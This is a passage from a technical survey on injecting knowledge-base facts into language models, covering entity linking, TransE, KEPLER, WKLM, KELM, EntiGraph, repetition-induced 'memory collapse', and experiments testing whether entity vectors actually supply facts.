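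A linker trained as part of a larger model may be less accurate than a specialised one. On a standard set of news articles, KnowBERT's linker had an F1 of 74.4 with Wikipedia entities, while the best specialised system in the comparison had 82.6. Peters and colleagues suggest that the gap is partly because the test covers only named entities, while KnowBERT also links common nouns.

Rare entities are especially hard to link. *Investigating Entity Knowledge in BERT with Simple Neural End-To-End Entity Linking* (2020) examined 100 errors of a BERT-based linker. The most common error was returning no entity, probably because the correct entity seldom appeared in the training data.

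Linkers based on large language models make mistakes too. *EntGPT* (2024) describes one linker that matched Iran's Ministry of Defense to Japan's. According to *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025), another such linker often chose an entity that was too broad or too narrow, and sometimes gave no answer even when the right entity was on its list of candidates. But some apparent errors come from the tests. For example, the linker identified "Stefani" as Gwen Stefani, but the answer key listed Lady Gaga.

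### Missing entities

Even ERNIE's table of 5 million entities covers only about 4% of the items now in Wikidata. If an entity isn't in the model's table, ERNIE processes its name as ordinary text, while LUKE gives all such entities the same "unknown" vector. The million entities in Févry and colleagues' table cover 86% of Wikipedia's links, but the table has no entries for dates. When asked what international day falls on 19 September, their model answered "Pearl Harbor Remembrance Day" instead of "Talk Like a Pirate Day".

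Even when an entity has an entry, a model that learns entity vectors from text needs repeated exposures to it, just as it does for facts in its ordinary parameters. Févry and colleagues' model did much worse when the answer was an entity that appeared fewer than 100 times in its training text. KnowBERT uses fixed vectors, so it can use the vector of an entity that its own training text never mentioned. But computing that vector requires a description or triples, and a rare entity may have few of either.

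### Many facts in one vector

A knowledge base can list any number of facts about Dylan separately, but in ERNIE they all have to share 100 numbers. TransE has particular trouble when a subject and relation have several correct objects. *Knowledge Representation Learning* (2018) gives the example of two US presidents, Barack Obama and George W. Bush. If both triples fit exactly, then

Obama = United States + president = Bush

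and the two men have the same vector. In practice, other facts about them pull the vectors apart, and TransE settles on a compromise that fits none of the facts exactly. Relations that hold in both directions, such as "sibling of", cause a similar problem. If a + r = b and b + r = a, then r must be zero and a must equal b. According to *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), TransE works well when each subject has one object and each object one subject, but a large share of relations are not like this.

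The compromise affects how well TransE can recover triples. Bordes and colleagues tested it with vectors of 50 numbers on a sample of 14,951 entities from Freebase, an older knowledge base. They removed the subject or object from triples TransE had not been trained on and had it rank all entities as replacements. The right one was in the top ten 47% of the time. For 50,000 triples from the training set, the figure was 43%, though this test probably penalised TransE for ranking other correct answers higher. In a test with a million entities, which did apply this penalty, the figure was 34% for new triples. Looking up a triple in the knowledge base itself would return the stored answer every time.

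Longer vectors can help, but the length needed depends on the knowledge base. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025) proves a minimum length for a related class of methods, which score every candidate entity with a linear output layer. This minimum grows with the number of entities and with how densely facts connect them. Giving well-connected entities more space than rare ones can also help. In an experiment in *Relations Are Channels* (2026), this improved the ranking of missing entities by 1.2 points while using about the same amount of memory.

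## Can a knowledge base supply the training task or the training text?

Models with added entity vectors depend on entity linkers that make mistakes and entity tables that are incomplete. A developer can avoid both problems by using the knowledge base only during training, either to create an extra training task or to supply text. The finished model is then an ordinary Transformer, and as *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) points out, such training tasks add no overhead when the model is in use.

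### Spotting a swapped name

Xiong, Du and colleagues (2019) trained a model called WKLM to detect false statements, as described in *Pretrained Encyclopedia*. A program uses hyperlinks and the alternative names listed in Wikidata to find entities in Wikipedia articles. It then replaces some of these entities with random ones of the same type. For example, "Blowin' in the Wind is a song by Bob Dylan" might be changed to name Joni Mitchell. The program never replaces two neighbouring entities, because changing every name in a sentence could produce a true statement by accident. It makes ten versions of each passage, with different replacements.

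For each name, the model uses the vectors of the words just before and after it to calculate P, the probability that the name is the original one. The loss is

loss = −log P, if the name is original

loss = −log(1 − P), if the program replaced it

The loss is 2.3 if the model gives "Joni Mitchell" a P of 0.9, but only 0.1 if it gives the name a P of 0.1. To spot the swap, the model has to use what it knows about the song or clues elsewhere in the passage. Salient span masking also concentrates training on names, but it makes the model fill in the name instead of judging whether it is the right one. WKLM continues BERT's blank-filling at the same time, but hides 5% of tokens instead of 15% and puts no blanks inside names. The knowledge base supplies only names and types, and the facts come from Wikipedia's text.

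Xiong and colleagues tested recall with 1,000 incomplete statements for each of ten Wikidata relations. The models ranked several hundred candidate answers, mostly of the right type. On average, WKLM had a correct answer in its top ten 28.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a BERT model of the same size and 16.3% for GPT-2. For statements about people's children, WKLM scored 63.5% and BERT 9.0%, but for places of death, BERT scored 43.0% and WKLM 26.5%. The test somewhat favours WKLM, because it was trained to judge whether a name of the right type fits a sentence.

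WKLM also had a million more training steps than the BERT model it started from. Xiong and colleagues therefore gave BERT another million steps of ordinary blank-filling on Wikipedia:

| Model | TriviaQA | Quasar-T | FIGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 48.7 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| BERT with a million more steps | 52.0 | 42.3 | 54.2 |
| WKLM | 52.2 | 43.7 | 60.2 |

TriviaQA and Quasar-T are sets of quiz questions, which the models answered using retrieved passages. More training on plain text accounts for nearly all of the gain on TriviaQA and more than half of the gain on Quasar-T. On the entity-typing test FIGER, the extra text didn't help. The whole gain came from the swapping task, but the test set is so small that this amounts to only about 30 names.

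### One network for words and triples

KEPLER, from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, learns from the triples themselves. TransE stores a vector for each entity, but KEPLER computes the vector from a description. It feeds the opening section of the entity's Wikipedia article into RoBERTa and takes the output vector of a special token at the start of the text. For the triple (Blowin' in the Wind, composer, Bob Dylan), the network processes the descriptions of the song and of Dylan, which gives the vectors s and o. The relation "composer" has its own learned vector r. As in TransE, s + r should land near o, and the distance d between them enters the loss:

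triple loss = −log σ(γ − d_true) − log σ(d_false − γ)

The program makes the false triple in the same way as for TransE. The margin γ was 4 in the version for language tasks, and σ is the logistic function. If the true triple has a distance of 2 and the false one a distance of 5, the loss is 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44. Training lowers it by pulling the first pair together and pushing the second apart. The network fills in blanks in ordinary text as well, and the two losses are simply added:

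loss = triple loss + blank-filling loss

Both parts of the training objective change the same parameters. When trained with the triple loss alone, the model lost much of its ability to process language, and its F1 on TACRED fell to 62.0.

Wang and colleagues trained KEPLER on Wikidata5M, their own collection of 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million triples. Because KEPLER works from descriptions, it can compute a vector for an entity that wasn't in its training data, which ERNIE can't do. In a test with about 7,500 new entities, KEPLER ranked the right one in the top ten 71.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an older method that also used descriptions. TransE did better on entities that were in the training data, ranking the right one in the top ten out of all 4.6 million 39.2% of the time, compared with 24.4% for KEPLER. One reason is that running a full Transformer on every description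 is slow, so KEPLER could compare each true triple with only one false one, while TransE used 64.

To separate the effect of the triples from that of more text, Wang and colleagues also trained RoBERTa further on the same books and Wikipedia articles, without triples. All three models in this table have the size of the smaller BERT:

| Model | TACRED | Open Entity | LAMA, T-REx facts |
|---|---|---|---|
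| RoBERTa | 70.7 | 75.4 | 24.7 |
| RoBERTa with more text | 70.2 | 74.3 | 23.2 |
| KEPLER | 72.0 | 76.2 | 24.6 |

The extra text slightly lowered the scores, perhaps because it was less varied than RoBERTa's original corpus. Adding the triples more than made up for this on the first two tests, in which the model interprets a given sentence. But after training on 20 million Wikidata triples, KEPLER recalled Wikidata facts no better than the RoBERTa model it started from.

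This is probably because the triple loss never makes the model produce a name. The description of a song usually mentions who wrote it, so the network can bring the two vectors together by reading the description, without remembering anything. KEPLER did learn something about the names themselves. When Wang and colleagues reduced the TACRED sentences to the two names, its F1 was 48.9, compared with 46.8 for RoBERTa trained on more text.

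### Triples next to sentences

Baidu tried a third kind of task on a much larger scale in its ERNIE models, which are unrelated to the ERNIE of Zhang and colleagues. *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 375 billion tokens. Software pairs a triple from Baidu's knowledge graph with an encyclopedia sentence that mentions both of its entities, and the model reads the two together as ordinary tokens. Training hides either the relation in the triple or some words in the sentence. With the Dylan triple next to "Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind in 1962", the model can predict a hidden "composer" from the sentence or a hidden "wrote" from the triple. It trains on several other tasks at the same time, including predicting the next word and restoring hidden names.

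The knowledge graph holds more than 50 million facts, but it supplied only 0.7 billion of the corpus's roughly 540 billion tokens. ERNIE 3.0 set new records on 54 Chinese language tests. On questions written for a knowledge base, it answered 20.6% correctly without being shown any examples, compared with 14.2% for PanGu-α, a model with 13 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues attribute this lead to the training task that used triples, but the two models also differ in their training text and other training tasks.

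The only cleaner comparison uses a small version with 12 layers. Adding the triple task raised its scores on two tests by 1.8 and 1.6 points. In both tests the model names the relation between two entities in a sentence, which is almost the same as restoring a hidden relation.

*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extends the design to 260 billion parameters. One added task trains the model to distinguish genuine passages from ones that ERNIE 3.0 wrote, so that it can later rank its own drafts by credibility. Another trains it to write text with a given topic, length or sentiment. Titan beat earlier models on 68 datasets, but it was far larger than ERNIE 3.0, so its scores can't show how much the triples contributed at that size.

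### Turning Wikidata into sentences

If the aim is for a model to state facts, it makes sense to train it on sentences that state them. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, built a system called TeKGen that verbalises Wikidata automatically. Filling in a template for each relation would be simpler, but it produces sentences such as "Michelle Obama's height is +71 inch". TeKGen works in four steps:

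1. A program collects examples of how people express triples. It searches the opening section of each entity's Wikipedia article for sentences that name the object of one of its triples. This matched 16 million of 45.6 million triples to 8 million sentences.
2. The researchers train a T5 model to write the sentence when given the triples. Wikipedia sentences often contain facts that the triples lack, so the model learns to make things up. Given only a wrestler's dates of birth and death, it called him an Albanian actor. A short second round of training on a small, clean dataset reduces such inventions.
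3. The program groups up to five triples about the same entity, choosing relations that often occur together in Wikipedia sentences, and the model turns each group into one sentence.
4. A BERT model scores how well each sentence matches its triples, and the program discards the worst 1%.

The resulting KELM corpus has 18 million sentences and 286 million words. Human raters gave the sentences for 200 groups of triples an average of 4.4 out of 5 for accurate meaning and 4.6 for fluency. Sentences from a model trained on the Wikipedia matches alone scored 2.7 for meaning.

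Agarwal and colleagues added KELM to the documents searched by REALM, a model that looks up documents before it answers. They didn't test whether a model can store KELM in its parameters.

| Documents REALM can search | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | LAMA, Google-RE | LAMA, T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 38.8 | 40.8 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Wikipedia and raw triples | 40.3 | 42.9 | 76.3 | 68.8 |
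| Wikipedia and KELM | 41.5 | 43.9 | 80.3 | 69.1 |
| KELM only | 22.6 | 41.2 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Adding the raw triples, without turning them into sentences, produced more than half of each improvement. KELM alone was enough for WebQuestions, whose questions were written with a knowledge base in mind, but it couldn't replace Wikipedia for the search queries in Natural Questions.

As training text, KELM has two weaknesses. It states each triple only about once, whereas models needed 100 to 1,000 exposures in the experiments with invented biographies. It also covers only direct relations. If Wikidata lists Y as X's child and Z as Y's child, KELM contains no sentence saying that Z is X's grandchild.

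### New passages from a few documents

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) presents EntiGraph, a method that addresses both weaknesses, though it starts from documents rather than a curated knowledge base. It is meant to teach a model the contents of a small collection in which most facts appear only once.

First, a language model reads a document and lists its important entities, including people, places and concepts. Then, for each pair of entities and for many groups of three, it rereads the document and writes a new passage about how they relate. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs, so even a short text can yield hundreds of different passages. The list of entities and their possible connections resembles a knowledge graph, but EntiGraph writes no triples and has no schema.

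Yang and colleagues took 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens and used GPT-4 to expand them to 455 million, 350 times as much. They then continued pre-training Llama 3 8B on this text, mixed with ordinary web text to limit forgetting, and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

Without extra training, the model scored 39.5%. Training on EntiGraph's passages raised this to 56.2%, and the score was still rising with the logarithm of the amount of text when the passages ran out. Training on the original documents instead lowered the score below 39.5%. Training on paraphrases of the documents helped, but adding more paraphrases improved the score much less than adding more EntiGraph passages. Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrase, so they didn't compare the two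 methods at the full amount of text.

When the original model could search the documents during the test, it scored 60.4%, so training on the passages provided 80% of the benefit of searching. The model that was trained on the passages and could also search scored 62.6%.

Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4, which is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B and could read the documents while it wrote. Its passages could contain conclusions that the smaller model would not have reached from the same text. GPT-4's memory of the documents can't explain the result, because it scored only 51.3% without them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which restates the EntiGraph results, treats whether a model can improve its pre-training without an outside teacher as a separate question.

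### Why rewording is not enough

Varied wording matters partly because a model that has seen a fact in only one sentence may learn the sentence instead of the fact, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with biographies. Paraphrases also vary the wording, but they did worse than EntiGraph. A paraphrase of a page usually keeps the same facts next to each other. If one chapter connects A with B and another connects B with C, no rewording of either chapter mentions A and C together. EntiGraph prompts for a passage about A and C, so the writer has to explain how B connects them.

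Yang and colleagues turn this idea into a simple mathematical model. They assume that a language model memorises the links it reads and infers nothing further. Each new passage picks two entities at random and, if a chain of stated links connects them, adds the links from the first entity to everything along the chain. The share of all possible links that the model knows after t passages is then about

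known links ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

- p is the share of links that the documents state directly.
- C is the share that new passages can add. It depends on how many pairs of entities a chain connects, because EntiGraph only rearranges what the documents contain.
- aₖ is the chance that a single passage adds a particular link. Some links are easier to reach than others, and μₖ is the share of links with that chance.

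A link with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each passage is still missing after 1,000 passages 37% of the time. Easy links appear early and hard ones much later, so the curve rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off at p + C. A curve of this shape closely fits the measured accuracy, but that is only modest evidence for the explanation, because the researchers chose the constants to fit and many slowing curves would look similar over this range.

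### How many repetitions are too many?

Developers who generate text can also decide how often to repeat each fact. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more repetition eventually made recall worse. They took 28,108 Wikidata triples about capitals, colours, industries, locations, materials and shapes, and turned each into a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris". They then took a corpus of educational web pages, removed paragraphs that contained all parts of a triple, and inserted each sentence between 10 and 10,000 times. They trained seven models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on the resulting 58 billion tokens.

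The test was multiple choice. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Accuracy first rose with the number of insertions, then fell, and at the highest numbers it ended up below that of a model trained without the inserted sentences. Lv and colleagues call this memory collapse, and describe the curve with the formula

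P(F) = a · F^b · e^(−cF)

P is accuracy, F is the number of insertions per fact, and a, b and c are constants fitted for each model. The factor F^b describes the benefit of repetition, and e^(−cF) describes the damage. Accuracy peaks where the slope is zero, at F = b/c. For instance, if b were 0.1 and c were 0.0005, accuracy would peak at 200 insertions. The formula fitted better than four alternatives, with an R² of 0.97.

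Larger models were more accurate but peaked earlier. To predict the peak for models too expensive to test, Lv and colleagues propose the Knowledge Infusion Scaling Law:

best F = A / C^α + E

where C is the computing used for training, about 6 × parameters × training tokens, and A, α and E are fitted constants. This formula has a problem when the amount of text changes. It implies that more training tokens lower the best number of insertions, just as more parameters do. But when Lv and colleagues enlarged the corpus to 75 and 100 billion tokens, the peak moved to higher numbers. The formula can therefore be used only for a fixed amount of text, with new constants for each amount.

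### Facts or templates?

Lack of space can't explain the collapse. Even at 50 bits each, 28,108 facts would need only 1.4 million bits, about 1% of what the smallest model could store at 1 bit per parameter. Repetition doesn't always erase facts, either. Basareh and colleagues' models recalled every fact after up to 40,000 exposures, although they trained only on facts.

The wording is a more plausible cause. In the main experiments, each relation had a single template, so a model read the same sentence about France up to 10,000 times. The test then asked for the fact as a question. Like the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on fixed wording, these models may have learned the sentences perfectly while becoming worse at answering questions about them. Checking whether they could still complete the original sentences would help settle this, but the study tested memory only with questions.

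Lv and colleagues did test more varied templates and concluded that variety makes little difference. They inserted each fact 100 times in total:

| Model | 1 template | 10 templates | 100 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 377 million parameters | 36.0% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 562 million parameters | 34.2% | 38.0% | 37.8% |

The gains are larger than they look because guessing already scores about 25%. Above that baseline, the score with 100 templates was about a quarter higher than with one template in the smaller model, and more than a third higher in the larger one. Part of this could be random variation, since the table covers only two models and which of the two scores higher varies by column.

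More importantly, all these results are for 100 insertions, so they don't show whether varied wording would prevent the collapse at 1,000 or 10,000, where a single template does the most damage. EntiGraph's results suggest it might, because accuracy kept rising as the varied text grew to 350 times the length of the original. But EntiGraph started from a much larger model that was already trained, so the two experiments are hard to compare. For now, the collapse is a good reason not to repeat one template thousands of times, but only weak evidence that a model can see a fact too many times.

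### What generated text changes

A model learns a verbalised triple like any other sentence, within the same limits on exposure and capacity. Much of Wikidata would fit within those limits. Writing KELM's 45 million triples in 100 ways would take about 29 billion words, a small addition to the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. At Lu and colleagues' rate of 67 parameters per triple, storing the triples would take about 3 billion parameters, or more if the model also has to learn from ordinary text. No experiment described here has tested this with a whole knowledge base.

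A developer can use the knowledge base to control which facts the model reads and how often, as Gu and colleagues did with their short entries about people. EntiGraph shows that a developer can get some of this control without a curated knowledge base, by having a language model decide what to write about. The reliability of the facts then depends on the documents and the model that rewrites them.

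Other advantages of a knowledge base are lost when it is converted to text. Correcting a Wikidata entry has no effect on a model that has already trained on the old sentence. Wikidata also gives each footballer called Edu a separate identifier, but the text drops these identifiers, so a model trained on KELM can tell the players apart only if the sentence includes a detail such as the year of birth.

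## Do models with linked entities use the facts they are given?

ERNIE, KnowBERT and LUKE can keep the identifiers that verbalised text loses, and all three scored higher than the models they were built on. The added facts may not have caused these gains, because the models also had extra parameters and more training on Wikipedia, either of which could help. One way to check is to give a model the wrong entities and see whether its score falls.

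### Random entities and noise

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this with five methods on 12 datasets. Besides ERNIE, KnowBERT and LUKE, they tested K-BERT, which inserts triples into the text, and KeBioLM, which adds entity vectors from a medical vocabulary.

Normally, a sentence about Bob Dylan comes with Dylan's entity. In the random condition, it comes with any entity from the knowledge base, perhaps a Norwegian lake. In the noise condition, random numbers replace the entity's vector. The researchers used the same condition for fine-tuning and testing, so the models could adapt to it, and averaged five runs. They tested noise on only three of the methods. The table shows one dataset for each method and all three for ERNIE:

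| Method and test | Matching entities | Random entities | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| ERNIE, TACRED | 63.79 | 63.73 | – |
| ERNIE, FewRel | 87.87 | 85.62 | – |
| LUKE, SQuAD | 86.22 | 86.15 | 86.09 |
| KnowBERT, word meanings (WiC) | 69.53 | 69.25 | – |
| K-BERT, names in medical records | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| KeBioLM, names of diseases (BC5) | 87.96 | 88.57 | – |

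On every dataset except FewRel, scores with matching and random entities differed by less than one point, and random entities sometimes did better. BERT's published score on Open Entity is 73.56, so ERNIE got most of its gain there even with random entities.

Some of these comparisons are too imprecise to show much. On TACRED, the standard deviation between runs was 3.6 points, larger than ERNIE's originally reported gain of 2 points. Both averages were also below BERT's published 66.0. On Open Entity, the standard deviation was only 0.3 to 0.4 points for matching and random entities, but the comparison could still miss a benefit of a few tenths of a point.

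Fu and colleagues also took trained ERNIE models and changed the entities only at test time. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of the predictions stayed the same. Predictions are more likely to stay the same on this test because the right answer is "no relation" for about 80% of its examples. Even so, at most about 60 of the 15,509 predictions changed.

### The exception

On FewRel, at least, ERNIE's score depends on which entities it receives. It scored more than two points higher with matching entities than with random ones. Its score with random entities, 85.62, was close to the 85.79 that its developers reported without entities.

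Fu and colleagues, who report this result in an appendix, suspect that the vectors reveal the answer, because in TransE the difference between two entity vectors approximates the relation the model has to name. However, ERNIE's developers had removed the tested facts from the knowledge base. TransE could still infer some of them from similar facts, but that would be a legitimate use of a knowledge base.

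The quality of the links may also matter. FewRel comes with the correct entities, and Poerner and colleagues report that ERNIE's table covers 96% of the data. On Open Entity and TACRED, ERNIE relies on the automatic linker TAGME and may learn to ignore entities that are often wrong or missing.

ERNIE may also need only a small part of the information in the vectors. Fu and colleagues gave an ordinary BERT model a short note after each sentence saying what kind of thing an entity is, such as "Grumpy Cat cat animal". This raised its FewRel score from the published 84.89 to 87.34, about four fifths of the gain that ERNIE made with matching entities. Notes about random entities lowered the score to 83.43. They conclude that a small, clean set of concepts works better than a large knowledge base. This fits their finding that the advantage of matching over random facts generally shrank as they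 added more Wikidata triples to each sentence. On Open Entity, however, correct notes scored only 0.4 points higher than random ones. In a trial with ChatGPT, correct notes raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 46 out of 50, which could easily be chance.

### Why would random entities help?

Fu and colleagues suggest that added entities act like data augmentation. In image recognition, developers often train a model on slightly altered copies of each picture so that it can't memorise the originals. Random numbers mixed into a sentence's vectors could have a similar effect. Open Entity has only 2,000 training examples, which a model with 110 million parameters can easily memorise.

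A model that does much better on its training examples than on new ones may be memorising. For ERNIE on Open Entity, this gap shrank whether the added entities were matching, random or noise. The researchers present reduced memorising as one possible explanation among many for ERNIE's gain over BERT. They took BERT's scores from earlier papers instead of running BERT themselves, so different training settings may also account for part of the apparent gain.

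The study's main limit is that it gave ERNIE random entities only during fine-tuning and testing. ERNIE had already trained on Wikipedia with matching entities. If that training had stored useful information in the model's ordinary parameters, changing the entities later would make little difference.

A later experiment avoids this problem. In Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *KnowLA*, the base model is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which had no entity vectors in pre-training. The researchers froze it and trained only a new layer that adds entity vectors, along with small modules that adapt the model to following instructions. They compared TransE vectors from Wikidata and from the common-sense collection ConceptNet with random vectors:

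| Added to Llama 2 | TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 68.70 | 56.92 |
| Also random vectors | 69.34 | 57.49 |
| Also Wikidata vectors | 68.92 | 57.90 |
| Also ConceptNet vectors | 69.40 | 58.39 |

On TriviaQA's quiz questions, random vectors did better than vectors from Wikidata and almost as well as those from ConceptNet. On CommonsenseQA, they produced about 40% of the gain from ConceptNet vectors. The differences are small, and the study does not report how much results varied between runs. Luo and colleagues think the vectors help the model recall facts it already holds. With ConceptNet vectors, for example, the model correctly answered that Lewis Carroll's Snark turned into a Boojum, although ConceptNet has no entry for "Boojum". But random vectors worked nearly as well on TriviaQA, so this help seems to depend little on what the knowledge base contains.

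Random vectors are also a milder test than random entities. If Dylan's vector is random but stays the same throughout, the model can still use it to recognize that two mentions refer to the same person.

### Scrambled graphs

Some question-answering systems use a second network to process the part of a knowledge graph that relates to a question. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two such systems with ConceptNet and then scrambled the graph before testing them. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, one system scored 68.0% with the real graph and 62.0% without one. It still scored 67.3% after the researchers shuffled the relations between links, and 67.6% when they deleted all but ten links in the entire graph.

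On CommonsenseQA, the same system scored 57.2% with the real graph and 53.4% without one, and shuffling the relations removed the whole gain. This test's questions were written from ConceptNet, so ConceptNet's links are more likely to be relevant. Raman and colleagues also trained a program to alter the relations while preserving accuracy, and the system kept more than half of the gain with the altered graph. This is weaker evidence that the system doesn't use the facts, because the program could learn to leave useful signals in place.

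A system can also use a graph without using individual facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, found that a very simple network that counts features of the graph outperformed more elaborate ones on both tests. Counting could help because, for example, a correct answer might have more links to the words in the question than a wrong one. But counting can't explain the gain on OpenBookQA with only ten links left. That gain may have come from the entity vectors or the way the extra network changed training.

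### A probe for individual facts

Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, looked for traces of individual facts in ERNIE and K-Adapter, the model that adds small trained modules to RoBERTa. Their probe works as follows:

1. The researchers run each entity's name through the original model and the enhanced one, and average the vectors of its tokens. Each entity then has a vector from before the knowledge was added and one from after.
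2. They train a small network to predict the later vectors from the earlier ones. For each entity, it can use the entity's own earlier vector and those of its neighbours in the knowledge graph.
3. The network gives the entity and its neighbours weights that add up to one. A high weight for Kirkcaldy in predicting Adam Smith's later vector suggests that the enhanced model has linked Smith more closely to his birthplace.
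4. A triple counts as integrated if its weight is above 0.1.

The fact linking Smith to Kirkcaldy had a weight of 0.108, just enough to count, but the weight for the Mauna Kea Observatory and Hawaii was too low, at 0.060.

By this measure, K-Adapter had integrated 28.9% of its triples. Hou and colleagues put the share at 20–30% for both models, but their detailed results for ERNIE are for entities rather than triples, and about two thirds of the entities passed.

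The threshold affects the result, and the researchers chose it by hand. Because the weights add up to one, an entity can have at most nine neighbours with weights above 0.1. If a country has 1,000 neighbours, the probe must count at least 991 of them as missing, whatever the model has learned. This may partly explain why 59% of triples passed when neither entity had any other links, but only 24% when both were well connected. The probe also ignores which relation a triple states, so it can't distinguish a place of birth from a place of death. The figure of under 30% therefore doesn't measure the share of facts the model could state.

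The threshold doesn't easily explain how poorly K-Adapter did on dates. Fewer than 0.01% of its triples about dates of birth or death passed, compared with 11% for places of birth. Hou and colleagues point out that language models handle numbers and time poorly. K-Adapter's training task, choosing the relation that a sentence expresses, may be another reason. To choose "date of birth", the model only has to detect that the sentence mentions a birth and a date, and doesn't need to store the date itself.

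To check the probe, the researchers retrained K-Adapter on only the 10% of its sentences that went with integrated triples. Its F1 scores were close to those of the full version (75.95 versus 75.94 on Open Entity, and 76.59 versus 76.69 on FIGER). Models retrained on only the knowledge that the probe had rejected did worse on FIGER, so the probe seems to pick out the more useful training data. The Open Entity result is less informative because, in K-Adapter's original tests, RoBERTa scored 76.23 on that dataset without an adapter, so the adapter may not have improved performance there.

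Hou and colleagues also argue that more training sentences would not help. Their evidence is that a triple's weight had almost no correlation (−0.0055) with the number of sentences that expressed it. They didn't train K-Adapter on a larger corpus. The corpus they used had 5.6 million sentences for 1.3 million triples, or about four per triple, while models in the experiments with invented biographies needed at least 100 exposures. The lack of a correlation among facts that mostly appear a few times is weak evidence of what 100 sentences per fact would do.

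### Where entity vectors do help

Fu and colleagues mostly used tests that give the model a sentence or passage and ask about its content. If a sentence states that someone wrote a song, the model can name the relation without knowing who the person is. Entity vectors should matter more when the answer depends on who the person is and isn't in the text.

Poerner and colleagues tested this with their model, E-BERT. They took entity vectors computed from Wikipedia's text and links, converted them into the form of BERT's token embeddings, and placed each entity's vector in front of its name. They did not train BERT any further, so neither extra text nor data augmentation can explain any gain.

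After questions with names that hinted at the answer were removed from LAMA, BERT answered 20.2% of the remaining questions correctly, ERNIE 24.7%, KnowBERT 24.6% and E-BERT 31.1%. E-BERT still scored 28.2% when the entity's vector replaced its name entirely. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi's language, KnowBERT made the same wrong guess as BERT, while ERNIE and E-BERT answered French.

E-BERT is good evidence that a model can use facts in an entity vector. It doesn't show that triples are a better source of those facts than text, because its vectors came from Wikipedia. The form of the vectors also matters, since E-BERT scored 88.4 on FewRel while the same vectors without the conversion barely improved on BERT.

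There is also evidence that models absorb some of the benefit during pre-training. Ri, Yamada and Tsuruoka (2021), in *mLUKE*, extended LUKE to 24 languages, with one vector for Tokyo whatever the language of the text. They started from a multilingual model called XLM-R and measured the effect of each addition. After fine-tuning on English questions, the models had to find answers in passages in several languages. In the mixed test, the question and the passage were in different languages:

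| Version | XQuAD | MLQA, mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 72.0 | 33.4 |
| More training on text | 72.4 | 50.2 |
| Entities in pre-training only | 73.6 | 54.0 |
| Entities in pre-training and use | 74.2 | 55.6 |

Pre-training with entities produced about two thirds of the gain beyond that from extra text, even when the model was given no entities in use. Testing with random entities during fine-tuning would not have shown this. Adding entities in use helped more on the mixed test, where the model must recognise the same entity under names in two languages. In a larger version of the model, adding entities in use raised the score by only 0.3 points on the mixed test and did not improve it on XQuAD.

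Absorption doesn't explain all of ERNIE's gain on FewRel, since the model lost most of that gain when it was fine-tuned without entities. Extra training on Wikipedia may account for some of the gain that remained.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out why entity vectors help, researchers would have to change the entities in pre-training as well. They could train four versions of ERNIE on the same text for the same number of steps:

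- **Text only:** the model receives no entities.
- **Matched:** each mention comes with the right entity and its TransE vector.
- **Shuffled:** each entity permanently receives another entity's vector. Dylan's might come from a lake, but it would be the same at every mention.
- **Random:** each mention comes with a newly drawn entity.

Each version would then receive the same kind of input in fine-tuning and testing. The possible explanations predict different results:

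| Main cause of the gain | Expected result |
|---|---|
| More training on Wikipedia | All four versions score about the same |
| Data augmentation | The three versions with entities score about the same, and higher than text only |
| Recognising the same entity again | Matched and shuffled score about the same, and higher than random |
| Facts in the vectors | Matched scores higher than shuffled |

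The researchers should also test the matched version without entities. If it still outperforms the text-only version, it gained the benefit during pre-training. The tests should include tasks that supply a sentence, such as Open Entity, and questions that depend on an entity's identity, such as the LAMA questions whose answers can't be guessed from names, because the cause of the benefit may differ between them.

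Févry and colleagues came close to this experiment when they compared starting vectors from TransE with random ones. But their model then adjusted the vectors using text, so both versions could learn the same facts.

Fu and colleagues left out pre-training partly because of the computing it requires, but models of this size need only a modest amount. Poerner and colleagues report that the version of KnowBERT with both knowledge sources was trained on no more than four graphics cards.

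## Which way gives more accuracy for the same size and cost?

Entity vectors take up memory, and a model needs extra training to use them. A developer could use the same resources for a larger model or more text, so a fair comparison has to measure parameters and computation as well as accuracy.

### Entities as Experts against T5

The closest direct contest dates from 2020, when Entities as Experts and Google's T5 models answered the same closed-book questions. These are the scores of Févry and colleagues for their model and of Roberts and colleagues for T5:

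| Model | Parameters | TriviaQA, test set | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 50.1 | 37.2 |
| Entities as Experts | 367 million | 53.4 | 39.0 |
| T5-11B with salient span masking | 11 billion | 60.5 | 40.8 |

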